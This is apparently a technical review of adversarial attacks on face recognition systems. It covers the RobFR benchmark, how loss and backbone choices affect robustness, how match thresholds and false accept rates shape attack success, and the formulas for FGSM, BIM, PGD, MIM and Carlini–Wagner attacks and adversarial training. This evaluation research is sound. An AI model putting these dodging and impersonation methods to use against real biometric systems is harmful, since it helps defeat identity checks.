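| MobileNetV2 | MobileNetV2 | CosFace | 2.90 | 99.3% |
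| ShuffleNetV1 | ShuffleNetV1 | CosFace | 1.46 | 99.5% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | CosFace | 1.83 | 99.2% |
| ResNet50 | ResNet50 | CosFace | 40.29 | 99.7% |
| Softmax-IR | IResNet50 | Softmax | 43.57 | 99.6% |
| SphereFace-IR | IResNet50 | SphereFace | 43.57 | 99.6% |
| AM-IR | IResNet50 | AM-Softmax | 43.57 | 99.2% |
| CosFace-IR | IResNet50 | CosFace | 43.57 | 99.7% |
| ArcFace-IR | IResNet50 | ArcFace | 43.57 | 99.7% |

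The paper calls the SphereFace loss A-Softmax and the CosFace loss LMCL, for "large margin cosine loss". ResNet50 and IResNet50 are residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. MobileNets and ShuffleNets are small networks designed for phones.

Three of the nine defended models put a transformation in front of an ordinary model: JPEG compression, a reduction in the number of colour levels, or random resizing and padding. Their accuracy on unaltered LFW pairs is between 99.4% and 99.6%. The other six were trained adversarially. Two of them use the general methods PGD-AT and TRADES and reach about 91% on the same pairs, while four combine adversarial training with the SphereFace, AM-Softmax, CosFace or ArcFace loss and reach 85.0% to 88.9%. Yang and colleagues trained the PGD-AT and TRADES models on CASIA-WebFace, using a nine-step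 attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

Adversarial training uses the vectors Wⱼ again, because the attack inside the training loop searches for a change that raises the classification loss. The benchmark instead attacks the distance between two embeddings, so it tests the defended models against a different objective from the one used in training.

The two commercial services, from Microsoft and Tencent, had accuracies of 98.8% and 99.5% on LFW. Nobody outside the companies knows their backbones, losses or training data, and each returns a score on its own scale. Yang and colleagues could therefore use only transfer attacks on them, with the four public checkpoints as surrogates.

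### What the two controlled series can show

Isolating the effect of a loss requires comparing models that are otherwise the same. RobFR contains two series of models that each vary one component. Five models share the IResNet50 backbone and differ in their loss, while seven share the CosFace loss and differ in their backbone. CosFace-IR belongs to both series, which together make up the eleven models that Yang and colleagues trained.

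The loss series happens to include two models trained with the same loss, AM-IR and CosFace-IR, because AM-Softmax and CosFace are one formula published under two names, as the paper's list of losses notes. The two models behave differently, so the loss is not all that matters. AM-IR has an accuracy of 99.2% (about 48 wrong decisions in 6,000) and a threshold of 1.083, while CosFace-IR has an accuracy of 99.7% (about 18 wrong decisions) and a threshold of 1.552. Under an iterative white-box attack with the ℓ∞ norm, the median change needed for dodging was 1.41 steps for AM-IR and 1.78 for CosFace-IR, the lowest and highest values among the five losses.

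Something other than the formula must explain this. The margin, scale or training schedule may have differed, or the two runs may have reached different solutions by chance. A reader can't tell which, because the list of models gives each one's backbone, loss, size, accuracy and threshold, but not its margin, training set or schedule. The effect was large enough to produce the whole spread between the five models, so small differences between losses in this series are weak evidence about the losses themselves.

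The backbone series has a different weakness, which is that its networks vary in design as well as size, from 1.20 million to 43.57 million parameters. Only ResNet50 and IResNet50 are close in size. The series can show that a large residual network behaves differently from a small phone network, but separating the effects of size and design would take several sizes of each design.

Each of the two series also varies only the loss or only the backbone, so the pool doesn't cover every combination. No model combines ArcFace with a MobileNet, for example, so the pool can't show whether a loss that helps a large network also helps a small one. Covering every combination of four losses and seven backbones would take 28 models, or 84 if each were trained three times to measure the variation between runs. That is a lot of computing, but training just two backbones several times with each loss would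 already give better evidence about the losses than a single run per loss.

### Why downloaded checkpoints can't isolate a loss

The four public checkpoints in RobFR differ in too many respects for a comparison of this kind. FaceNet and ArcFace have different losses and backbones, and their published versions were trained on very different data, about 200 million private photographs for FaceNet and 5.8 million for ArcFace. Even models with the same loss can behave differently. The public SphereFace checkpoint misclassifies 1.8% of clean LFW pairs and SphereFace-IR 0.4%, whereas the models trained with the five losses on one backbone misclassify between 0.3% and 0.8%.

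Such differences can reverse the ranking of two losses, as happened with CosFace and ArcFace on MegaFace. The best single CosFace model in the original paper, trained partly on private photographs, identified 82.72% of faces correctly, compared with 81.03% for the ArcFace model of Deng and colleagues. When Deng and colleagues retrained CosFace on their own data with the same 100-layer backbone, it reached 80.56%, slightly below ArcFace, so its original advantage had come from something other than the loss.

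Losses can also differ in more than their margin. On one 64-layer network trained on CASIA-WebFace, CosFace reached 77.11% on MegaFace and SphereFace 72.72%. But CosFace also fixes the length of the embedding during training, which SphereFace leaves free. When Wang and colleagues fixed the length for SphereFace too, its score rose to 75.42%, so more than half of CosFace's lead came from fixing the length.

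The choice of margin matters as well. On CASIA-WebFace with a 50-layer backbone, Deng and colleagues obtained 95.56% for ArcFace and 95.44% for CosFace on CFP-FP. Changing ArcFace's margin between 0.4 and 0.55 moved its accuracy between 95.32% and 95.56%, so the 0.12-point gap between the losses is smaller than the 0.24-point range from tuning ArcFace alone. On AgeDB-30 the gap was 0.59 points and the range from tuning was 0.22, which is better evidence of a real difference, though each accuracy comes from a single training run. Their version of SphereFace did no better than ordinary softmax on either test set.

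Downloaded checkpoints are still useful. If someone has to choose between two published files, testing them shows which is more robust, whatever the reason. Real attackers are also likely to use public checkpoints as surrogates. A benchmark can include these checkpoints for both purposes while keeping them out of any average labeled "ArcFace" or "CosFace".

### Toolkits for training controlled series

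Several public projects supply what a controlled series needs. InsightFace, the project behind ArcFace, is the source of many later models. Deng and colleagues released their cleaned training data, code, trained models and training logs with the ArcFace paper. The code can split the layer of vectors Wⱼ across several graphics cards. For a million people, this layer takes up about two gigabytes of memory, and they trained on that many identities with eight ordinary cards at 800 photographs a second. A researcher with the hardware can therefore change the loss and retrain on the same data.

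For *FaceX-Zoo*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained two controlled series of models themselves. One series has 12 backbones trained with the same loss, MV-Softmax, which puts more weight on misclassified examples. The other has a single small backbone, MobileFaceNet, trained with eight different losses. They trained all the models on one cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, for 18 passes through the data with the same batch size and learning rates. The table shows the range of accuracy within each series.

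| Test set | 12 backbones, one loss | Eight losses, one backbone |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | 99.55–99.88% | 99.55–99.65% |
| CPLFW (pose) | 82.60–89.98% | 83.03–83.85% |
| AgeDB-30 (age) | 95.78–98.13% | 95.38–96.23% |
| RFW, African subset | 88.32–96.52% | 85.88–89.25% |
| MegaFace (first match correct) | 87.88–97.75% | 82.95–90.39% |

RFW is a test set for differences in accuracy between ethnic groups. On every set, the backbone made a larger difference than the loss, although most of the spread between losses on MegaFace comes from AdaCos. Without it, the scores range from 87.27% to 90.39%. The eight losses are also similar to one another. They include ArcFace and the CosFace formula but not plain softmax, SphereFace or triplet loss, so the table does not measure the effect of having a margin. The loss might also matter more on a larger backbone than on MobileFaceNet.

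These results measure accuracy, and robustness may follow a different pattern. FaceX-Zoo's release included the trained models, so a robustness benchmark could attack both series without training anything. Because the models share training data and a schedule, they are better suited to studying causes than a collection of well-known checkpoints. RobFR's loss series has fewer models but would complement them, since it uses the much larger IResNet50 backbone, while FaceX-Zoo compares losses only on a small network.

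Two other toolkits are useful mainly for building new series. *Face.evoLVe* (2021) describes a library that covers detection, alignment, embedding and matching, with interchangeable backbones and losses. The library is intended partly for reproducing existing models for comparison, and users can add their own. OpenSphere, the code released with *SphereFace Revived*, focuses on angle-based losses. It would suit a study of whether fixing the embedding's length affects robustness, because the paper reports training SphereFace-R with the length free, fixed, or pushed towards a target by an extra penalty.

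### Newer collections and transformer models

All the undefended models in RobFR and all 12 backbones in FaceX-Zoo are convolutional networks, which build their description of a face from small neighbouring areas. Newer collections add vision transformers, which split the image into patches and can use information from all the patches to describe each one, starting at the first layer. Tests on a pool without transformers can't show whether findings about convolutional networks also hold for transformers.

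CVLface is a toolkit with training code, trained models and a separate evaluation package. Its models are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and their names usually include the loss, backbone and training set.

| CVLFace model | Backbone | Loss | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR18 | 18-layer residual network | AdaFace | CASIA-WebFace |
| IR50 | 50-layer residual network | AdaFace | MS1MV2 |
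| IR101 | 101-layer residual network | AdaFace | WebFace4M |
| ViT-base with KPRPE | Vision transformer | AdaFace | WebFace4M |

The first two models, described in the model cards *CVLFace Pretrained Model (ADAFACE IR18 CASIA)* and *CVLFace Pretrained Model (ADAFACE IR50 MS1MV2)*, differ in both backbone and training data, so either could explain a difference in robustness between them. The other two, both from the developer minchul, are closer to a controlled pair. *cvlface_adaface_ir101_webface4m* is a convolutional network and *cvlface_adaface_vit_base_kprpe_webface4m* is a transformer, but judging by their names, they share the same loss and training set.

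Even this pair doesn't isolate the effect of using a transformer, because the models also differ in size and inputs. The weights take 261 megabytes for the convolutional network and 460 for the transformer. Keypoint relative position encoding (KPRPE) also gives the transformer the positions of the facial landmarks as a second input. For the transformer, benchmark designers have to decide whether to keep those positions fixed during an attack or recompute them from the altered image. Loading the transformer may also be a problem, since druefena reported in *Outdated function get_models() used* that it failed to load, and other users had the same problem.

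*LVFace* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project from ByteDance, which trained a large vision transformer in several stages. In March 2025 the model took first place in an ongoing competition on recognising masked faces. The *LVFace* model card (2025) announces the release of the weights in August of that year and describes the accompanying code as an implementation for inference, that is, for running the trained model. This is enough for an attack with full access to the weights, provided the code lets gradients through, but not for retraining the network with CosFace or on another dataset. If LVFace proved more robust than the CVLFace transformer, the reason could be its size, data or training procedure.

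Some collections repackage models from elsewhere. Hugging Face's *UniFace model weights* page offers two AdaFace models, with 18 and 101 layers, and four versions of EdgeFace, a small network from the Idiap Research Institute, and lists the original source of each. Repackaging makes it easy to run many models through one interface, but it can also put the same weights into a pool twice under different names. The duplicated model would then count twice in any average. It would also spoil a transfer test, because an attack computed on one copy and tried on the other is a white-box attack. Comparing the models' embeddings of a few dozen photographs catches exact copies, whose embeddings will agree to within rounding error if the preprocessing is the same.

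## Setting the threshold for a match

A checkpoint turns photographs into embeddings but doesn't include a threshold for how similar two embeddings must be to count as a match, so whoever runs the benchmark has to supply one. The same checkpoint can look robust or fragile depending on the threshold, so a benchmark tests the two together.

### One attack, two thresholds

The strictest threshold in RobFR, 1.083, belongs to AM-IR and the loosest, 1.683, to MobileNet. As angles, they are 63° and 81°.

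Suppose an attack can increase or decrease the distance between two embeddings by 0.5. The table shows the attack's scores on a single model, first with AM-IR's threshold of 1.083 and then with CosFace-IR's 1.552.

| Pair and goal | Distance before | Distance after | Threshold 1.083 | Threshold 1.552 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, dodging | 0.8 | 1.3 | No match: attack succeeds | Match: attack fails |
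| Different people, impersonation | 2.0 | 1.5 | No match: attack fails | Match: attack succeeds |

The embeddings and the altered images are the same in both columns. The model looks weak against dodging and strong against impersonation with the strict threshold, and the reverse with the loose one. A benchmark that reports only one goal can therefore favour a model merely because of its threshold.

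### The threshold with the best accuracy

Yang and colleagues gave each model the threshold that maximised its accuracy on LFW. Half of LFW's 6,000 test pairs show the same person, so this rule gives false accepts and false rejects equal weight. It minimises the total number of errors but doesn't control how many are of each kind. SphereFace, with 98.2% accuracy, gets 108 pairs wrong, so its FAR could be anywhere from zero, if all 108 were false rejects, to 3.6% (108/3,000), if all were false accepts.

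The table lists every threshold with the highest FAR that the model's accuracy allows. The last column gives the median change needed for dodging divided by the median change needed for impersonation, under the iterative white-box attack with the ℓ∞ norm. A ratio above one means impersonation needed the smaller change.

| Model | Threshold (distance) | As a cosine | Highest possible FAR on LFW | Dodging ÷ impersonation |
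|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-IR | 1.083 | 0.46 | 1.6% | 1.53 |
| FaceNet | 1.159 | 0.42 | 1.6% | 0.89 |
| SphereFace-IR | 1.277 | 0.36 | 0.8% | 1.20 |
| SphereFace | 1.301 | 0.35 | 3.6% | 1.15 |
| Softmax-IR | 1.315 | 0.34 | 0.8% | 1.18 |
| ArcFace | 1.432 | 0.28 | 1.0% | 1.28 |
| ArcFace-IR | 1.445 | 0.28 | 0.6% | 1.38 |
| CosFace | 1.507 | 0.25 | 2.6% | 1.30 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.547 | 0.23 | 1.4% | 1.29 |
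| ShuffleNetV2 | 1.552 | 0.22 | 1.6% | 1.46 |
| CosFace-IR | 1.552 | 0.22 | 0.6% | 1.63 |
| MobileFace | 1.578 | 0.21 | 1.0% | 1.53 |
| ResNet50 | 1.618 | 0.19 | 0.6% | 1.51 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 1.619 | 0.19 | 1.0% | 1.66 |
| MobileNet | 1.683 | 0.16 | 1.2% | 1.47 |

Apart from AM-IR, models with looser thresholds tend to have higher ratios. The rank correlation is 0.90 over the other 14 models and 0.62 over all 15. If strangers' embeddings are nearly at right angles, at a distance of about 2, an impersonator has to reduce the distance by 0.84 to meet FaceNet's threshold but only 0.32 to meet MobileNet's. This probably partly explains why impersonation required a smaller change than dodging on nearly every model. AM-IR has the strictest threshold but still a high ratio, so a threshold is hard to interpret without knowing the distances the model typically produces.

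Yang and colleagues also fitted thresholds on LFW for the two commercial services, 0.326 for Microsoft's and 51.23 for Tencent's, each on the service's own scale. A customer would more likely use a threshold from the provider's documentation, and the attack might succeed more or less often at that threshold.

### A common false accept rate, and how finely LFW can measure it

The main alternative is to fix the FAR and derive the threshold from it. The tester sorts the distances of all the different-person pairs and sets the threshold so that the chosen share falls below it. For a FAR of 1% on LFW's 3,000 different-person pairs, the threshold is just above the 30th smallest distance. Every model then accepts unaltered photos of two different people as a match equally often. Models still differ in how often they reject two photos of the same person, and those that do so more often have a higher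 dodging rate even before any attack.

One false accept among the LFW test's 3,000 different-person pairs is a FAR of 0.033%, so the test can't resolve a rate below that. The estimate is rough at higher rates too. If the pairs were independent, 30 false accepts would be consistent with a true FAR between about 0.7% and 1.4%, and three would be consistent with one between 0.02% and 0.29%. A threshold with no false accepts could still have a true FAR of 0.1%.

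LFW contains many more possible pairs than its standard test uses. One photograph of each of its 5,749 people gives 16.5 million different-person pairs, but these are far from independent, because each photograph appears in 5,748 of them. For this reason, Parlayıcı and colleagues give their sample size as 500 when they calibrate thresholds on 124,750 pairs formed from 500 photographs. Labeling errors also matter more at low FARs. A FAR of one in a million would allow about 17 false accepts among the 16.5 million pairs, so a few people listed under two names could noticeably shift the threshold.

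### Attack papers use 1%, NIST one in a million

Recent papers on protecting photographs from face recognition mostly set a nominal FAR of 1%. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined 13 methods published between 2021 and 2026, and read the code where it had been released. Ten of the methods used the same cosine thresholds for four models: 0.167 for IR152, 0.241 for IRSE50, 0.409 for FaceNet and 0.302 for MobileFace. The earliest copy they could date is in the July 2021 test script of Adv-Makeup, another such method. That script lists thresholds for each model at FARs of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and later papers used the 1% threshold. Seven later code bases repeat the values to six decimal places. None of the papers explains how the values were computed.

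The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs a continuing test of face recognition software, uses much lower rates. It calls the FAR the false match rate, and the share of same-person pairs rejected the false non-match rate. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, a trade-press summary of NIST's October and November 2026 results, gives false match rates of one in 100,000 for police mugshots and one in a million for border photographs. The attack papers' 1% is a thousand times the mugshot rate and ten thousand times the border rate.

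NIST's rates are test conditions for software that developers submit, and deployed systems may run at other rates. According to slides from NIST, the owner of a system sets its threshold to implement a policy. From 30 November 2026, developers new to NIST's identification test must first show a false non-match rate of at most 2.5% at a false match rate of one in a million, comparing visa photographs with border photographs. About three in ten of the algorithms with a published result do not meet this standard, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

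The choice of FAR can change an attack's score a lot. Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same altered photographs of 142 people at three FARs, resizing the whole photograph each time. A standard transfer attack succeeded at dodging in 43.5% of cases at a FAR of 10%, 52.3% at 5% and 74.7% at 1%. A lower FAR requires greater similarity for a match, so a smaller change to the photograph is enough to prevent one. The same images would therefore dodge a system with a FAR of one in a million at least as often as one at 1%. Impersonation gets harder as the FAR falls, so impersonation success rates measured at 1% probably overstate the danger to a border gate.

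A loose threshold also makes it easier for one image to match many people. *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication* (2024) describes an "average face" computed from 50 people and tried on 108 others. On one system it matched 39.44% of users. The paper links such matches to higher thresholds, which are looser on a distance scale.

### The same threshold on different inputs

A threshold calibrated to a FAR of 1% gives that rate only on inputs like those used to calibrate it. Parlayıcı and colleagues checked the four inherited thresholds on clean photographs, prepared in two ways.

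| Model | Inherited threshold (cosine) | FAR on aligned crops | FAR on whole photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

Whole photographs of different people share backgrounds and framing, which makes their embeddings more alike. Holding MobileFace's FAR at 1% requires a cosine threshold of 0.402 on whole photographs, but only 0.288 on aligned crops. The photographs in this check had no identity labels, so some pairs could have shown the same person. Parlayıcı and colleagues repeated the check with one photograph per labelled person and got a similar pattern, with FARs of 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops and 1.5% to 8.9% on whole photographs.

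A cosine threshold that is too low makes the system accept too many pairs of images as matches, so dodging looks harder than it should and impersonation looks easier. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the threshold for their own runs of two published impersonation methods, the success rate on the same altered images fell from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN and from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM. Their DiffAM success rate was already far below the original paper's 75.79% before the correction, so the 14.7% does not correct the published figure.

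The threshold also depends on how many photographs of each person are on file. If a system accepts a face that matches any of them, each extra photograph gives a stranger another chance to be accepted. To keep the FAR at 1% on whole photographs, IR152 needed a cosine threshold of 0.228 with one stored photograph, 0.296 with four and 0.322 with nine. A threshold taken from a benchmark that compares single pairs would therefore be too low for a system that checks each face against several photographs.

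The mix of people in the calibration set also affects the threshold, because a single threshold can produce quite different false match rates in different groups. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) covers an analysis at an overall false match rate of 0.0003. West African subjects had the highest disparity of any regional group for 97.3% of the algorithms.

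Calibration photographs should also be separate from the test photographs. In an annex on demographic differences, NIST took the threshold from a separate experiment on mugshots of different people, where it gave a false match rate of 0.00003, and applied it to every group. Yang and colleagues fitted their thresholds on LFW and then attacked LFW pairs, so each threshold was already adjusted to the people in the test. This probably helps a model only slightly, because each threshold is a single number fitted on 6,000 pairs, but a separate calibration set would rule out any such benefit.

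### Pairs that were wrong before the attack

The attack success rate also depends on which pairs it counts. Yang and colleagues count all pairs, including those the model already got wrong. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Diverse Parameters* (2024) likewise divides by the total number of pairs. Kaznacheev and colleagues count pairs whose similarity "drops below" the threshold, which could mean all pairs that end up below it or only those that started above it.

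Let e be the share of pairs wrong before the attack and s the share of the remaining pairs that the attack reverses. If the attack never corrects a wrong decision, the reported rate is

R = e + (1 − e)·s

and so

s = (R − e) / (1 − e)

SphereFace's clean accuracy of 98.2% gives e = 1.8%, so an attacker who changed nothing would have a success rate of 1.8%. A reported success rate of 10% would mean that the attack reversed 8.4% of the model's correct decisions. The table repeats the calculation for other models in RobFR, assuming that each model's clean errors divide evenly between same-person and different-person pairs.

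| Model | Clean error | s if R = 10% | s if R = 20% | s if R = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace-IR | 0.3% | 9.7% | 19.8% | 49.8% |
| SphereFace | 1.8% | 8.4% | 18.5% | 49.1% |
| PGD-AT (defended) | 8.7% | 1.4% | 12.4% | 45.2% |
| AM-AT (defended) | 15.0% | not possible | 5.9% | 41.2% |

The errors may not divide evenly between false accepts and false rejects. If all of SphereFace's 108 clean errors were false rejects, 3.6% of its dodging pairs would be wrong before any attack, and a reported 10% would mean s = 6.6%. The correction matters most for adversarially trained models under weak attacks, where a benchmark is supposed to show the benefit of the defence.

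Minimum perturbations have the same problem. Yang and colleagues define the minimum perturbation as zero for a pair the model already gets wrong. For AM-AT, these zeros would make up 15% of the values, so the median over all pairs would be only the 41st percentile of the pairs the model got right. That median would understate how well the defence protects those pairs.

Counting only the pairs a model classified correctly before the attack isolates the errors the attack causes, but it can make an inaccurate model look more robust than it is. The pairs AM-AT gets wrong are probably its hardest, so leaving them out means testing it on easier pairs than the other models are tested on. Using only pairs that every model gets right avoids this. For the 15 undefended models, that would remove at most 10% of LFW's pairs, even if no two models made the same mistake. Including the adversarially trained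 models could remove many more.

Dividing by all pairs is still reasonable for measuring how often the system will be wrong under attack, whatever the cause, and anyone who knows e can convert either rate into the other. At strict thresholds, e can be substantial even for good software. According to Biometric Update, at a false match rate of one in a million, software that rejects about 0.15% of genuine travellers in the visa comparison rejects close to 4% when the photograph comes from a self-service kiosk.

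### What to report

Readers need four things to interpret a success rate:

- **The rule and the resulting threshold**, for each model and on a stated scale. For SphereFace in RobFR, this is the best accuracy on LFW and a distance of 1.301.
- **The calibration data**, including the number of people and pairs, how the software cropped and aligned the faces, and whether any of the photographs also appear in the test.
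- **The FAR at that threshold**, measured on the inputs used in the test and given with the number of false accepts. SphereFace's overall accuracy only places it between 0% and 3.6%.
- **The clean error**, separately for same-person and different-person pairs, along with the denominator of the success rate.

Publishing each pair's distance before and after the attack would let readers apply their own threshold. This works for attacks that push the distance as far as the budget allows, but not for Carlini and Wagner's attack as Yang and colleagues adapted it, because the formula it optimises includes the threshold and doesn't reward pushing the distance past it. Measuring such an attack at a new threshold requires recomputing the altered images.

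## Attacks with full access to the model

An attacker who has the checkpoint and knows the threshold can compute how every pixel value affects the decision. Few real attackers have both, but an attacker with less information can't do better in principle, so benchmarks usually start with this case. RobFR uses four white-box algorithms. Yang and colleagues first posted it in July 2020 as *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition* and revised it in September 2021.

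### Three attacks that need a budget

All four algorithms use g, the gradient of the distance D between the altered photograph x′ and the reference r. Since D = 2 − 2 f(x′)·f(r),

g = −2 Jᵀ f(r)

where J lists how fast each number in the embedding changes with each pixel value. Software gets g from one backward pass through the network. The formulas below are for dodging. For impersonation, the attacker subtracts each step instead of adding it.

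The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the whole budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(g)

Every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction increases the distance. With an ℓ2 budget, the step follows g itself, scaled to length ε, so pixel values with more influence on the distance change more. FGSM takes little computation but is weak, because g describes the network only close to x, and the best direction at x may be a poor one farther away.

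The basic iterative method (BIM) recomputes the gradient after each small step of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(gₜ))

The clip function keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the noise attack in FACESEC, is nearly the same procedure but usually starts from a random point within ε of the original. The random start matters when the reference is the unaltered photograph, as in most work on protecting one's own pictures. Without it, the distance starts at zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and gives the attack no direction.

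The momentum iterative method (MIM) steps along a running total of past gradients:

mₜ₊₁ = μ·mₜ + gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₁
xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(mₜ₊₁))

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops one large gradient from dominating the total, and μ sets how much of the previous total to keep. Adding up gradients this way smooths out directions that keep reversing, which mainly helps when the attacker wants the image to mislead other models as well.

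### Carlini and Wagner's attack without class scores

Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a wrong decision. Against an ordinary image classifier, the attacker minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c·max(0, Z_right − Z_best other)

where Z_right is the model's score for the correct class and Z_best other is the highest score among the rest. The second term is positive while the classifier is still right and zero once another class has caught up.

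An embedding model has no class scores, so Yang and colleagues used the distance and the threshold τ instead:

- dodging: minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c·max(0, τ − D(x′, r))
- impersonation: minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c·max(0, D(x′, r) − τ)

In the example from the first section, the threshold is 1.1 and the new photograph starts at a distance of 0.40. For dodging, the second term therefore starts at 0.70c. It shrinks as the distance grows and reaches zero at 1.1, leaving only the first term, which pulls the image back towards the original. The attack therefore settles right at the threshold.

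The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the attack keeps the first term low by barely altering the photograph, and the decision does not change. If c is too large, the attack crosses the threshold but alters the photograph more than it needed to. Carlini and Wagner's procedure tries several values of c and keeps the smallest successful change.

### From single attacks to a curve

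FGSM, BIM and MIM need a binary search to find the minimum perturbation. Suppose an attack fails at a perturbation size of 0 and succeeds at 4. The tester tries 2. If that succeeds, the minimum lies between 0 and 2, and the tester tries 1 next. After ten rounds, the interval is 4/1,024 wide, or about 0.004.

The search is expensive. Ten rounds of a 20-step attack on 6,000 pairs take 1.2 million gradient computations for a single model.

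It also assumes that an attack that works at one budget will work at any larger one. This is true of the best possible attack, because an image that reverses the decision at a budget of 2 is still allowed at 3. It may not be true of FGSM, which always uses the whole budget and can overshoot when the step is longer. The search can then miss a smaller change that would have worked.

Plotting the share of pairs whose minimum perturbation is within each budget gives a curve of attack success rates, which starts at the clean error rate and rises towards 100%. The median is the budget at which the curve crosses 50%. If the attack never succeeds on a pair, that pair's minimum counts as infinite. A single such pair makes the average infinite, but the median stays finite unless they make up at least half the set.

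Two curves can cross, and the median then hides the crossing. Suppose five pairs have these minima on two models:

| | Minimum perturbations | Median | Success at 0.5 | Success at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0% | 100% |
| Model B | 0.2, 0.3, 1.1, 2.5, 3.0 | 1.1 | 40% | 60% |

Model B has the higher median, but it is the worse choice against an attacker limited to 0.5.

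The relationship between an attack's budget and its success rate can also differ between groups of faces on the same model. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) report a white-box PGD attack with 20 steps and an ℓ2 budget. At a budget of 0.25, it succeeded on 26.4% of images from LFW and 89.9% from FairFace, a dataset in which more than three quarters of the faces are non-Caucasian. At 0.75, it succeeded on 99.8% of both. A benchmark run only at the higher budget would have missed the difference. The two datasets differ in more than ethnicity, so the result doesn't establish the cause.

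### Loss or architecture

C&W is the natural choice for comparing RobFR's undefended models in the ℓ2 norm, because it minimises that norm directly. The median perturbations on LFW are tiny. In the two controlled series, which vary either the loss or the backbone, they range from 0.39 to 0.85 steps (root mean square) on the 255-step pixel scale. Changing 15% of the pixel values by one step each gives 0.39, and changing 72% gives 0.85.

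| Models compared | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Five losses on IResNet50 | 0.70–0.85 | 0.49–0.71 |
| Seven backbones with the CosFace loss | 0.59–0.85 | 0.39–0.55 |

RobFR's claim that architecture matters more than the loss fits the dodging results, where the medians differ by up to 0.26 across backbones and 0.15 across losses, but not the impersonation results, where the figures are 0.16 and 0.22. In relative terms, the two impersonation ranges are almost equal, with the highest median about 1.4 times the lowest in each.

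AM-IR and CosFace-IR have the same backbone and loss formula, so comparing them provides a check on these comparisons. Dodging required 0.74 on AM-IR and 0.85 on CosFace-IR, a gap of 0.11. Impersonation required 0.49 and 0.55, a gap of 0.06. The sampling of test pairs is unlikely to explain these gaps, because a median over 3,000 pairs is uncertain by only about two percentiles either way.

This gap allows a rough estimate of how much the medians would spread if neither loss nor backbone had any effect. Five random draws from a bell curve spread, on average, 2.06 times as far as two draws, and seven draws spread 2.40 times as far. If training the same model again typically moves its median as much as the gap between AM-IR and CosFace-IR, the expected and observed spreads are:

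| Comparison | Expected from repeated training alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Losses, dodging | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Backbones, dodging | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Losses, impersonation | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Backbones, impersonation | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Only the loss's effect on impersonation stands out, which is nearly the opposite of the paper's claim. But the estimate comes from a single pair of models. AM-IR and CosFace-IR may also have been trained with different margins or schedules, in which case true repeats would vary less. Differences in threshold may contribute to the spread in impersonation, but they can't explain all of it, because AM-IR has the strictest threshold of the five models and the lowest impersonation median.

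The ranking of the losses also depends on the attack, which is another reason not to choose a loss because of a small gap. AM-IR had the lowest dodging median of the five under BIM with the ℓ∞ norm, but another model had a lower median under C&W, at 0.70.

FACESEC found ArcFace more robust, but the models it compared also differed in backbone and training data. RobFR compared losses on the same backbone, and ArcFace-IR had no such lead there. CosFace-IR had the highest median for dodging attacks under BIM, and none of the other four losses exceeded its median of 0.85 under C&W.

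The two studies don't directly conflict, because FACESEC's evidence for ArcFace comes mainly from attacks with worn objects. Its noise attack could hardly have shown differences between the models when the attacker had full access, because it used a budget of 8, several times the change that reverses a typical decision in RobFR, and succeeded on 98% of photographs on average. Results at a smaller budget or across a range of budgets would have been more informative.

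### Is impersonation harder?

C&W and BIM each needed a smaller median change for impersonation than for dodging on 14 of RobFR's 15 undefended models, even though Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as the harder goal. Their description fits transfer attacks better. They report success rates of 76.7% for dodging and 65.0% for impersonation against Microsoft's commercial service, which they could attack only by transfer.

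With RobFR's loose thresholds, two strangers' embeddings start out close to a match, and an impersonator who has the gradient can aim precisely at the reference embedding. An attacker who computes the image on a surrogate loses that precision. This matters less for dodging, which only requires pushing the embedding away from the reference, and many directions will do. Impersonation requires bringing the embedding close to one particular point, so the same pixel changes must move x toward r on both the surrogate and the target. Whether impersonation is harder than dodging therefore depends on what the attacker knows. The evidence for the transfer half of this explanation is weak, since it comes from one commercial service with a threshold that the researchers fitted themselves. However, FACESEC's noise attacks are consistent with it, because without knowledge of the model they achieved dodging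 far more often than impersonation.

### What adversarial training gains and costs

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. For each batch of photographs, the software first searches for the change δ that raises the training loss most, then adjusts the weights w to lower the loss on the altered photographs:

min over w of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; w) ]

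Here y is the correct identity. Each training update with a nine-step attack, as in RobFR's PGD-AT model, takes about ten forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

TRADES, the other general method in RobFR, splits the objective in two:

L(x, y; w) + β·max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x), p(x + δ) )

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered photographs. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL to penalise any difference between the probabilities p that the model gives before and after the attack. Raising β makes the model more stable but less accurate.

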